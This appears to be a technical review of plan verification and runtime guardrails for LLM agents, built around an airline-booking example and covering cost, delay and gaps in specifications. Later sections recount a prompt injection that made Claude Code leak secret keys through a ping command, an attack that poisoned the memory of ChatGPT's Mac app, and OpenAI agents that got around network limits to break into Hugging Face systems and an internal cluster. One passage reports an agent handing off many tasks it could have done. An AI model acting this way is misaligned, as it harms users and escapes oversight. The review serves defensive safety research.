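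An agent could likewise take an action only if, whatever the result, it would still have a verified way to reach a safe stopping point. This is simple for RES123, because the agent can stop at any point before Cancel-Resv and leave the customer no worse off.

A rejected plan is harder to handle if the customer wants to cancel a flight and book a later one. If the agent stops after the cancellation, it can undo it only by rebooking the old flight, which works only if seats remain. The agent therefore needs to create a fallback before it cancels, for instance by reserving a seat on the later flight. If the airline has no way to hold a seat, this fallback isn't available.

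Many other tasks have the same difficulty. An agent can't unsend an email, and a company that stops halfway through moving its customer records may end up with two incomplete databases. An action meant to undo an earlier one can also fail. Sometimes stopping itself breaks a rule, as when an agent has taken a payment and must still send the customer a confirmation.

Driving has the advantage that physics limits what other vehicles can do in the next two seconds, while nothing comparable limits how many people might book the last seats between an airline agent's two calls. A full stop is also a suitable fallback in many driving situations, although Orzechowski and colleagues note that a car merging into or crossing another lane can't treat it as a safe state. A software agent needs a different fallback for each kind of task.

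RoboGuard returns its safety specification in place of a rejected plan, which keeps the robot within the rules but doesn't complete the task. For software agents, the best general approach is to put reversible steps first and check before each irreversible step that the agent can either finish the task or return to an acceptable state.

### Handing over to a person

When an agent can neither continue nor stop safely, a person is often the only fallback. Sometimes the rules require handing the case to a person anyway, as the airline's rules do when a customer wants to cancel a trip after flying part of it. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer wanted a credit-card purchase refunded to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. With Agent-C, the agent refused the refund and passed the matter to a human.

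Agents can also hand tasks to humans too readily. He and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, running without a guardrail, handed a human 23 of the shop tasks that required a change. If a company counted each of these handovers as a safe outcome, its record would show no failures even as many tasks waited for staff.

The person needs to know what the agent has already done, which action the checker blocked and which rule that action would have broken. The system has to check the facts again before it acts on the person's answer, as it does after a customer's slow reply. If no one replies or the agent runs out of retries, the system should refuse an irreversible action by default. Sah and colleagues' system accepted the last attempt so that the conversation could go on, and RefineAct let its agent make a blocked call after three failures. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but at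 an airline the agent would be cancelling real bookings.

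## What per-plan checking costs in time and money

Plan validation makes every customer wait a little longer, and the airline pays for extra model calls, even when the plan is correct. Certification in advance adds no wait for the customer.

Developers rarely measure how much overhead these systems add. Dantas and colleagues tabulated the overhead of six enforcement systems and found no figure for five of them. The sixth, AgentSpec, takes milliseconds per rule. None of the 38 studies in their survey reported how much longer a whole task takes with enforcement.

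### The parts of the delay

Plan validation can add time in five ways:

- The system grounds the rules in the present situation, which takes time *g*.
- The model writes a plan in a form that a program can check, which takes time *w*.
- The checker verifies the plan, which takes time *v*.
- If the plan fails, the model writes another and the checker verifies that one too.
- While the plan runs, a monitor spends time *m* on each of *k* tool calls.

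If the planner needs *N* attempts on average, the average added delay is

*D* = *g* + *N*(*w* + *v*) + *km*.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of passing and the planner may make up to *n* attempts, then

*N* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *p*.

The examples below use illustrative inputs, not measurements. In each, the model takes 2 seconds to write a plan, the verifier takes 0.5 seconds to check it, the planner has up to nine attempts, and the agent makes six tool calls.

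| Illustrative case | Grounding | Chance of passing | Check per call | Average added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules prepared in advance, program checks each call | 0.01 s | 50% | 0.001 s | 5.0 s |
| LLM grounds the rules for each request | 3 s | 50% | 0.001 s | 8.0 s |
| Plans fail more often | 0.01 s | 25% | 0.001 s | 9.3 s |
| LLM checks each call | 0.01 s | 50% | 1.5 s | 14.0 s |

In the first case, almost all the delay comes from writing and verifying the plan about twice. The last case is the slowest because the agent waits for an LLM six times, and a longer task would widen the gap.

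The formula probably underestimates the number of retries, because some requests are hard for the planner on every attempt. Without sub-plans, 23% of Soteria's plans passed on the first attempt. At that rate, 88% of the rest would have passed within eight retries, but only 52% did.

### How long Soteria takes

He and colleagues timed Soteria's planner and executor separately on the airline tasks. Each turn is one exchange between the customer and the agent.

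| Model | Planner, median | Planner, 99th percentile | Executor, median | Executor, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.53 s | 7.95 s | 0.93 s | 2.12 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 s | 4.67 s | 0.87 s | 2.24 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.83 s | 7.02 s | 0.62 s | 1.81 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.67 s | 7.84 s | 1.56 s | 2.34 s |

With GPT-5.4-mini, planning usually takes less time than execution, but in one turn out of a hundred it takes about 8 seconds or more. A customer would hardly notice the typical delay but might wonder what had happened during the longest.

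The planner's and executor's medians or 99th percentiles can't be added to get the figure for the whole turn. A turn with very slow planning may have quick execution, so the 99th percentile for the total could be well below 7.95 + 2.12 seconds. Average times could be added, but He and colleagues don't report them. They also don't report how much of the planner's time goes to the Dafny verifier.

The step monitor doesn't seem to slow the agent down. With GPT-5.4-mini, a typical step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it. He et al. think the monitored steps were faster because the agent had fewer mistakes to recover from. The two sets of runs contained different steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the time the monitor takes.

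### What Soteria adds to the bill

The table gives the average price of the model calls for one task, first without a guardrail and then with Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.031 → $0.125 | $0.036 → $0.154 | $0.045 → $0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.020 → $0.134 | $0.031 → $0.132 | $0.212 → $0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.076 → $0.132 | $0.074 → $0.195 | $0.341 → $0.083 |
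| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.318 → $0.796 | $0.370 → $0.640 | $0.972 → $0.431 |

The price rose in both customer-service settings and fell on Toolathlon with every model. He et al. attribute the difference to the number of plans. An airline customer may ask to cancel a flight, then ask about the refund, then ask for a later flight, and Soteria writes a new plan at each turn. Each time, the planner rereads the tool definitions, the airline's rules and a guide to the planning language. If the plan fails, the planner rereads them along with the error message. A Toolathlon task is a single request, so one plan covers it.

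Most of the increase in cost comes from planning rather than checking. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini cost $0.031 per task with no plan and $0.102 with an unverified plan. Verification and its retries raised this to $0.150, and the complete Soteria system, with sub-plans and the step monitor, cost $0.125. A company would therefore pay about a fifth more for Soteria if its agent already writes plans, and about four times as much if it doesn't. AgentSpec, which checks steps without a plan, cost $0.032.

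On Toolathlon, the plan saved money by preventing wasted steps. With Soteria, Gemini 3 Flash wrote files 62 times, compared with 281 times without a guardrail, and completed slightly more tasks. The saving for Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret because its cost fell by more than half but it also completed fewer tasks. Some of the saving may have come from stopping tasks sooner.

A fairer measure is the price per safely completed task, which is the price per task divided by the safe success rate. For Opus in the shop, that price fell from $0.80 to $0.71. On the airline tasks, it rose from $0.61 to $0.90 for Opus and from $0.09 to $0.21 for GPT-5.4-mini.

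These amounts are small next to the cost of staff. Suppose every task the agent doesn't complete safely costs $5 in staff time. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the total cost per task would be $3.33 without a guardrail, $2.53 with AgentSpec and $2.13 with Soteria. Soteria's 40-cent advantage over AgentSpec is uncertain, though, because it would shrink to about 5 cents with the average success rates from the five repeated runs.

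### Programs and language models as checkers

A program that applies fixed rules adds negligible delay. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision for its rule engine, although it tested only nine actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that checks actions with both rules and a language model. The rules took less than a millisecond, while checks by Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.1 seconds at the median and 4.8 seconds at the 99th percentile.

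The faster checker can be less accurate. *NEXUS* (2026) compares a monitor that runs on a single processor core with GPT-4o as a judge. The monitor took 0.2 milliseconds and GPT-4o about 1,200. The monitor scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that took 1.3 seconds per task to review an agent's actions, compared with 4.8 seconds for an LLM judge. Neither let an attacker fully achieve a goal, but the agent finished 51 of 64 normal tasks with the faster guard and 57 with the judge.

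*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in household robots. Rules alone added almost no delay, small trained classifiers added some, and systems that relied on LLMs added the most. Writing the rules formally doesn't reduce the delay much if the system still needs an LLM to apply them.

A delay of a second or two matters more when the agent works quickly. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds for each check by a model trained for the purpose. With about four checks per task, this came to 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a check took 1.6 seconds, while the agent needed 3.8 seconds per step. Retries add much more time. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a guardrail that sends risky plans back to the agent with feedback. It increased the average step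 from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, and the longest added delay was 24 seconds.

Microsoft has decided against using an LLM to allow or deny actions in its toolkit for governing agents. Its record of the decision, *ADR 0004* (2026), gives speed and reproducible results as reasons. It puts the delay from LLM guards at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, lower than most of the measurements above. The drawback of leaving out the LLM is that any judgement about open-ended text has to happen elsewhere, for instance when people draft the rules.

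Even a fairly elaborate program can be fast. Zhu and Wang timed 30,000 operations of their authorisation program on an Apple M4 Max computer:

| Operation | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change of plan | 0.084 ms | 0.225 ms |
| Authorise an action | 0.022 ms | 0.057 ms |
| Commit the action | 0.042 ms | 0.147 ms |

These times don't include the language model or the network. At an airline, fetching the current permissions from another computer could easily take longer than checking them.

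Zhu and Wang also tested larger plans. Raising the number of goals to 64 had almost no effect on checking time, but allowing 256 possible continuations made the median about 140 times longer than in the reference case. In the slowest accepted case, the 99th-percentile time was 27 milliseconds. The program's size limits help keep the delay this short.

### Certifying once or paying for every plan

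An airline pays for certification once per version of its agent, and for plan validation on every task. The two cost the same when

number of tasks = cost of certifying one version ÷ extra cost of checking one task.

The table roughly estimates this number from He and colleagues' airline prices and the 30,000 clean tests needed to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Model | Model calls for 30,000 tests | Extra price per task with Soteria | Break-even |
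|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | $930 | $0.094 | 9,900 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $9,540 | $0.478 | 20,000 tasks |

A large airline could reach either break-even point within days, so certification looks much cheaper. The break-even point is far higher with a step monitor alone. AgentSpec added about $0.026 per task for Opus, so certification would break even at roughly 370,000 tasks.

However, the comparison assumes that the agent passes its tests. Without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 18 of the 50 airline tasks and Opus in 9, so an airline that paid to test either agent would quickly find that it couldn't certify it.

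A certificate also gives less protection. Over 9,900 tasks, a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows about one violation. A stricter target doesn't change this. Suppose the airline wants to rule out a violation rate of *q*, each test costs *c*, and checking a plan adds *e*. It needs about 3/*q* tests, so testing breaks even with checking after 3*c*/(*qe*) tasks. At the rate *q*, the expected number of violations over that many tasks is 3*c*/*e*, which doesn't depend on *q*. It is about one for GPT-5.4-mini and two for Opus.

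The table also leaves out the cost of writing 30,000 realistic test cases. If each one cost $1, the break-even point for GPT-5.4-mini would rise from 9,900 tasks to about 330,000. The airline could reuse some of the cases for the next version. The cost of writing specifications doesn't affect the comparison much, because both methods need them.

### Caching plans

He and colleagues suggest that Soteria could store plans and reuse them for similar tasks, but they haven't tested this. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, measured the savings from reusing plans, but in agents without safety checks. After a successful task, their system removes names and numbers from the plan and stores it under a keyword. When a similar request arrives, a small model fills in the new details, so a large model doesn't have to plan from the beginning.

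On average, caching plans this way cut costs by 50% and delay by 27%, and the agents kept 97% of their original accuracy. The savings would probably be smaller with plan validation. If the small model changes any steps, the checker has to verify the plan again, so caching saves only the time needed to write the plan. The airline could avoid the repeat check by storing a verified plan in which only inputs such as the reservation number can change. Such a plan is much like one of Soteria's sub-plans.

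Storing facts is riskier than storing plans. *TwinHash* (2026) tests a cache of tool results. When the cache didn't track changes made by others, up to 66% of the database results it returned were out of date. When every change triggered a signal, none were, and the cache could still answer 7% to 79% of read requests. The airline can therefore store its cancellation plan, but it shouldn't store the answer from No-Flown unless the booking system reports every change.

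### Reusing verified parts

Soteria's sub-plans already let it reuse proofs. They cut the cost of an airline task from $0.150 to $0.120 with Gemini 3 Flash, but only to $0.149 with GPT-5.4-mini.

*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) measured a different kind of reuse. Before an agent issues a refund, a program works out everything the action would do, such as paying the customer and notifying the help desk. This analysis is still valid if someone changes the colours of the company's dashboard, but the program has to repeat it if the refund amount changes. If the company lowers its refund limit, the analysis is still valid but the agent may no longer have permission, so the program always checks permissions again.

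Reuse lowered the total cost by 3.5% in one programming language and 1.8% in another. In each language, the results for 5 of the 12 groups of test cases were also consistent with no saving. An ordinary program already costs little to run, so reuse can't save much. It should help more when it avoids a call to an LLM.

### Checking some actions more closely

A system can use a cheap check for most actions and an expensive one for the rest. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) evaluates this approach on recorded runs with and without attacks. A small classifier first checks where each argument in a tool call came from. If the result is inconclusive, a program compares the arguments with values from earlier harmless runs. An LLM judges only the calls that are still unclear.

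The LLM had to judge 3.1% of actions. The system allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. If each judgment took, for illustration, 1.5 seconds, the LLM would add an average of less than 0.05 seconds per action. The 3.1% figure depends heavily on the classifier. When hand-written rules replaced it, 31% of actions reached the LLM.

Agent-Sentry sorts actions by how hard they are to judge, not by how much harm they could do. An airline could also sort by harm and skip verifying plans that only look up information. Soteria verifies every plan, so its results don't show how much this would save.

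### Checking while the agent works

The agent can also carry on while the checker runs. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sherlock* with LLM verifiers that check the quality of an agent's answers. A single verifier could make a step up to 29 times slower and 53 times more expensive. Their system starts the next steps immediately and returns to the last verified result if the verifier makes a substantial correction. This cut the total time by up to 49%. The system also placed verifiers only at the steps where errors did the most damage, which cost 26% less than a method that searched for the best places to put them.

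Ro and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the agents followed rules, and their method relies on discarding work. An agent can discard a draft or a lookup, but not a cancelled booking. For RES123, the agent could call Get-Resv and No-Flown while the verifier examines the plan, then wait for approval before calling Cancel-Resv. If verification takes 2.5 seconds and the lookups take 1.5, the customer waits 2.5 seconds instead of 4. The step monitor still has to check the lookups first, because reading the wrong customer's record can also be a violation.

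## What a passed check does not cover

When Soteria accepts a plan for RES123, it has proved that the plan satisfies the airline's specifications, provided the tools behave as their contracts describe. The proof doesn't help if a specification differs from the airline's written rule, or if a tool does something its contract leaves out. It also covers only one plan at a time, and some rules limit the combined effect of many plans. And checkers that rely on an LLM sometimes accept plans they should reject.

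### Specifications that miss the rule

He and colleagues publish all their formulas, and some are looser than the rules they stand for:

| Written rule | Formula | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | The flight is cancelled or delayed, and the amount is either figure | $100 per passenger for a delay |
| Gift card payments must not exceed the card's balance | Each payment is no more than the balance | Two payments of $80 from a card that holds $100 |
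| No "rm -rf" (delete a folder and everything in it) or similar commands | The command contains none of four listed strings | The same deletion, typed as "rm -r -f" |

Formulas can also be too strict. One forbids any terminal command that contains both "rm" and a protected file ending such as ".csv". It would stop an agent from displaying a file called form.csv, because "form" contains "rm". This error remained even though the researchers had reviewed the formulas by hand and corrected others while auditing their results.

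LLMs make more of these errors when nobody reviews their work. *Planetarium* (2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 planning problems, each described in English. It counts a model's PDDL translation as correct only if the translation represents the same task as the reference. GPT-4o scored 96.1% for valid syntax and 24.8% for correct meaning, and the best specially trained model got 34.2% right. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have found similar gaps.

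*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini up to three attempts to translate each of 60 Planetarium problems into PDDL. A translation passed if a planner could solve it and an LLM critic found it faithful to the description. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested small models on temporal logic, and *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

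| Study and model | Passed the automatic checks | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LTLGuard, Mistral-7B | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| LTLGuard, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 92.8% | 67.1% |
| Rosa and colleagues, no example in the prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Rosa and colleagues, one example in the prompt | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Beyond Compilation, Lean agent | 87.2% | 57.7% |

The newest models are better at translating clearly worded text. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two models released after it, but a review classified only 4 of the 54 as translation errors. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that has several LLMs write temporal-logic formulas and uses the differences between them to guide corrections. The system reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered datasets.

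However, its developers had removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. An airline can't discard half its rules for being ambiguous. The system also struggled with driving laws, mainly because the formulas had no terms for things the laws mention.

### Rules with more than one meaning

Some rules can't be fully expressed in a formal language because they use words whose meaning depends on context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example "do not share sensitive data". A passenger's meal choice is routine information for the caterer, but it could reveal a religion or an illness to an employer. A formula has to list the protected fields and permitted recipients instead, and the list will miss cases that a person would recognise.

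The paper proposes a standard called mutual entailment. The written rules *N* and the formal rules *P* should lead to the same decisions:

for every reachable situation *c* and every action *a*: *N* permits *a* in *c* if and only if *P* permits *a* in *c*.

Nobody can check this directly, because *N* is in ordinary language and may have several meanings. Any automated test will sometimes be wrong. The paper therefore proposes three weaker measures: agreed definitions of terms such as "trusted site", restrictions on the language of the rules to make comparisons more reliable, and a limit on how far *P* may differ from *N*.

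Even numerical rules can be ambiguous. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, or 25% if they pay partly with credits, and pay a $10 processing fee. Credits cost $0.60 each, are worth $1, and can cover up to half the fee. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

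A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season. With credits, the fee is $38.125, which the visitor can pay with $23.125 in cash and 15 credits bought for $9. If the taxed "expense" is the $32.125 that the visitor spends, the total with tax is $35.34, which is within the budget. If it is the $38.125 fee, the total is $35.94. Paying without credits costs $35.75, so under the second reading the visitor can't afford the visit either way. An and colleagues use the first reading, but a program can't determine which one the park intended.

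Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Web Services product, tests a chatbot's answers against a company's rules. It has the same translation problem as a system that checks plans. An LLM first turns the rules into logic, and experts can correct the result. Three LLMs then translate each answer separately, and a logic solver compares the translations.

| Method | Invalid answers accepted | Valid answers accepted |
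|---|---|---|
| Three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| One translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judges must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| One LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 6.3% | 35.4% |
| The same judge with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% |

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for the strictest version, meaning that 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals. This measure differs from soundness in logic, and a system that rejected every answer would score 100%. The strictest version is the safest of the five, but it rejects about six out of seven valid answers, so an airline agent that planned under such a checker would hand most customers to a human.

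The three translations also share one formal version of the company's rules, so an error in it can affect them all without causing any disagreement. The system helps experts find such errors by generating test cases for them to check against their own understanding of the rules. An airline could test its specifications the same way. If its staff agreed with the formal decision in all 300 randomly chosen cases, they could use the rule of three to estimate that the rate of disagreement is below about 1%, but only for cases like those in the sample.

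Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a check that needs no reference answer. An LLM translates a law into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a program tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A difference between them reveals an error, but the check misses any misreading that persists through all three translations.

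*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) proves that its method selects safe translations, but the proof assumes a reliable judge of whether one statement follows from another. No such judge exists for ordinary language.

### A wrong model of the world

Soteria compares every tool result with the tool's contract, which exposes some false contracts, but it can't detect a false answer in the right form. If boarding data reach the booking system late, No-Flown may return true for a customer who is already in the air. The contract allows true, so the check passes. The check can also miss undeclared side effects. If Cancel-Resv also cancels a linked hotel booking, the returned record may still match the contract.

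The proof also simplifies how data move through a plan. The verifier labels each value with the tool that produced it so that it can enforce the rule that a refund amount must come from the reservation's record, but all calls to one tool share a label. Suppose a plan looks up RES123, which cost $100, and RES456, which cost $900, then refunds $900 on RES123. The amount came from Get-Resv and the plan looked up RES123, so this specification would accept the refund. None of the 24 airline formulas uses this kind of label, so the airline results don't depend on it.

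A checker also can't control actions that don't pass through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address would then send the keys to the attacker.

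The same paper discusses a more serious incident at OpenAI. In internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off, agents got around their network restrictions by using a shared service for downloading software. The restrictions covered the agents' direct connections, but the service made requests on their behalf. The agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

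An airline could create a similar gap by giving its agent a web browser. The agent could then cancel RES123 on the airline's public website without calling Cancel-Resv, and a monitor that checked only the booking tools would not detect the cancellation.

The model also excludes some acceptable behaviour. Soteria rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state. Its planning language has a "for each" step that repeats an action for every item in a list, but a plan can't contain an open-ended loop, such as searching for seats until one becomes free. The planner has to set a fixed number of searches or leave the repetition to the agent, and a proof of the plan doesn't cover steps the agent adds.

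### Longer plans

The range of 5 to 30 actions that Dantas and colleagues give for verified systems comes from a single study in their table of costs, the one by Ramani and colleagues. It describes what researchers have tested, not a fixed limit.

Length alone isn't the problem. A program can easily check 300 steps in a row if nothing branches. The difficulty is the number of situations that the plan could be in. Dantas and colleagues give the cost of a standard temporal-logic check as

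|*M*| × 2^O(|φ|),

where |*M*| is the number of states in the model and |φ| is the length of the formula. Each yes-or-no fact that the checker has to remember can double |*M*|. Ten independent facts give up to 1,024 combinations, and thirty give about a billion. Longer plans usually collect more facts, so they tend to be harder.

Developers can reduce the number of states by leaving out detail. Agentproof handles 5,000 nodes partly because it leaves out what the tools return, so it can't check whether No-Flown returned true. Developers can also split a long plan into segments and verify each against a contract, as Soteria does with sub-plans. The contracts must pass on every fact that a later segment needs. If the first segment checks for flown flights and the third cancels, the contracts between them must preserve the No-Flown result and the reservation it belongs to.

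Plan length is less of a problem for step monitors. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec's overhead per action doesn't grow with the length of the plan. A company can therefore monitor a programming task of several hundred calls, but without a check of the whole plan, it gets no advance warning of dead ends and unmet duties.

### Harm from plans that each pass

Suppose the airline lets its agent give a customer up to $200 in goodwill credit, and the checker applies this limit to each plan. A customer complains in five separate chats and receives $200 each time. Every plan passes, but the customer has received $1,000. In general, a limit *L* on each of *N* plans allows a total of *N* × *L*.

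If the airline meant $200 per customer per month, the checker needs a running total that outlasts the plan:

credit already given this month + credit in the new plan ≤ $200.

The check can still fail if two agents work at once. Suppose the limit is $200 and a customer who has received nothing opens two chats, and each agent proposes $150. Both checkers read a total of $0 and approve, so the customer gets $300. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the $150 in the same atomic operation that tests the limit. The second checker then reads that only $50 is left. If the first plan fails, the system releases the reservation.

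Harm can also build up through stored information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website could plant an instruction in the user's saved memories, and the app would then send all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A check of the later conversations alone could easily miss the cause, because the instruction arrived in an earlier session.

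Zhu and Wang address part of this problem. Their program checks whether an agent has split a forbidden result among several sub-plans that each look acceptable. But it covers a single task for one person or organisation, and the five goodwill chats would count as five tasks. Zhu and Wang treat the combination of separately approved tasks as a different problem.

Existing systems offer little help with teams of agents. Dantas and colleagues compared the safety topics that seven systems had addressed, and only Agentproof covered multi-agent safety, and then only partly. If agents have incomplete information about each other and remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can answer every question about what a group of them could bring about. An airline can still enforce a spending limit by keeping a shared total, but it has to know in advance which totals to track.

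### How missed plans add up

Let *u* be the share of proposed plans that are unsafe, *m* the share of those unsafe plans that the checker accepts, and *N* the number of plans proposed. The expected number of unsafe plans that the agent executes is

*N* × *u* × *m*.

Suppose an airline's agent proposes 1,000,000 plans a year, 2% of them are unsafe, and the checker misses 5% of the unsafe ones. The airline should expect 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1,000 unsafe plans to pass the check each year, or nearly three a day. A step monitor may still stop some of them during execution if its specifications are right.

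To bring the number down to one a year with the same planner, the airline would need a miss rate of 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the airline would have to test the checker on about 60,000 unsafe plans without a single miss. Collecting that many realistic unsafe plans would be difficult.

The miss rate also depends on which planner the checker works with. If both misread a rule in the same way, the planner will keep making exactly the mistakes that the checker overlooks. Suppose the checker misses 2% of ordinary mistakes but 90% of those that come from a shared misreading. If shared misreadings cause a tenth of the unsafe plans, then

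*m* = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 10.8%.

That is more than five times the rate for ordinary mistakes. A test with randomly damaged plans would contain few shared misreadings, so its estimate of *m* could be near 2%.

An and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors are common. One LLM judge accepted 6.3% of invalid answers. If three such judges erred independently, they would all accept only about 0.025% of invalid answers. When An and colleagues required three judges to agree, the judges still accepted 5.4%.

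Rosa and colleagues used the same model as translator and critic, and checked 24 of the translations by hand. The critic accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. The sample is too small to estimate the miss rate precisely, but this critic clearly isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

Retries make matters worse because the planner can keep going until something passes. Suppose the checker accepts every safe plan and the attempts are independent. The chance that the plan which finally passes is unsafe is then

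*um* / (*um* + 1 − *u*).

For an easy request with *u* = 2% and *m* = 5%, this chance is about 0.1%, the same as with a single attempt. But for a request so hard that 90% of plans are unsafe, with the same *m*, the chance is 31%, compared with 4.5% for a single attempt.

Real repair loops show signs of this. In *Beyond Compilation*, feedback from Lean helped the agent produce many more statements that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from statements with the wrong meaning. In one of Rosa and colleagues' tests, repair raised the share of translations that passed the checks from 40% to 42%, while the share that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%.

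A programmed checker like Soteria's avoids some shared errors because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement of each plan. But if an LLM drafted the formulas and the reviewers missed a mistake, the checker can still contain the same misreading of the rules as the planner. The count of zero violations can't reveal such errors, so an airline would learn more by having people compare a random sample of accepted plans with the written rules.

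### Reporting coverage, safety and delay separately

A single score can hide these gaps. Dantas and colleagues propose that researchers report three figures for each system:

- ***C*, coverage:** the share of the required safety properties that the system's specification language can express
- **SSR:** the safe success rate
- ***L*, delay:** the time that checking adds

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. To choose among the systems that no other dominates, a company sets a minimum coverage and a maximum delay, then picks the system with the highest safe success rate that meets both. Here is an invented example:

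| System | Coverage | Safe success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 4 s |
| B | 80% | 55% | 5 s |
| C | 60% | 75% | 1 s |
| D | 85% | 65% | 9 s |

A dominates B. A company that requires 80% coverage and allows 5 seconds would choose A, because C covers too little and D is too slow. If it could wait 10 seconds, it would choose D.

This is a sensible rule because a high safe success rate means little if the system can't express half the requirements. The check of traces and planned actions that missed 11 of Zhu and Wang's cases, for example, could not refer to resources or versions. But Dantas and colleagues found no study that reports all three figures consistently enough to apply the rule. CaMeLoT comes close to a coverage figure, since Nikolaou and colleagues could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules, or 79%.

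This definition of coverage counts every rule a language can express, even if nobody has written the rule in it or the written version is wrong. Soteria's language can express the correct compensation rule, so the loose formula would not lower its score. The definition also gives a ban on deleting customer records the same weight as a formatting rule. A company should therefore also report the share of its rules that it has formalised and reviewed, and list the most harmful violations separately.

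### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for nine main claims in their field with GRADE, a system from medical research. Each claim starts at "High" and drops a level for each of four possible problems: weak study design, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Two claims end at "Moderate" and seven at "Very Low". GRADE normally starts studies that are not randomised trials at "Low". Starting there would lower the two "Moderate" ratings, while the other seven are already at the bottom of the scale.

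"Very Low" means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one, but the problem can still be real. The flaw in the loose compensation formula, for example, needs no replication, because anyone can read the formula and construct a plan that wrongly passes the check. It is still uncertain how often such errors occur and how much harm they do.

Even one of the "Moderate" ratings deserves caution. It is for the claim that LLMs write temporal-logic formulas with valid syntax more than 90% of the time, which is of limited use when the main problem is whether the formulas mean what was intended. Three of the four studies cited for the claim are about translation in general, not agents. When three of the survey's authors repeated part of the screening, they all judged those three studies to be outside the survey's scope.

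The repeated search also found 11 relevant papers missing from the survey, ten of which had appeared before the original search. One person had selected the original papers. The survey is still a useful overview of the field, and its authors disclose these problems, but its counts and percentages describe its 38 studies better than they describe current systems.
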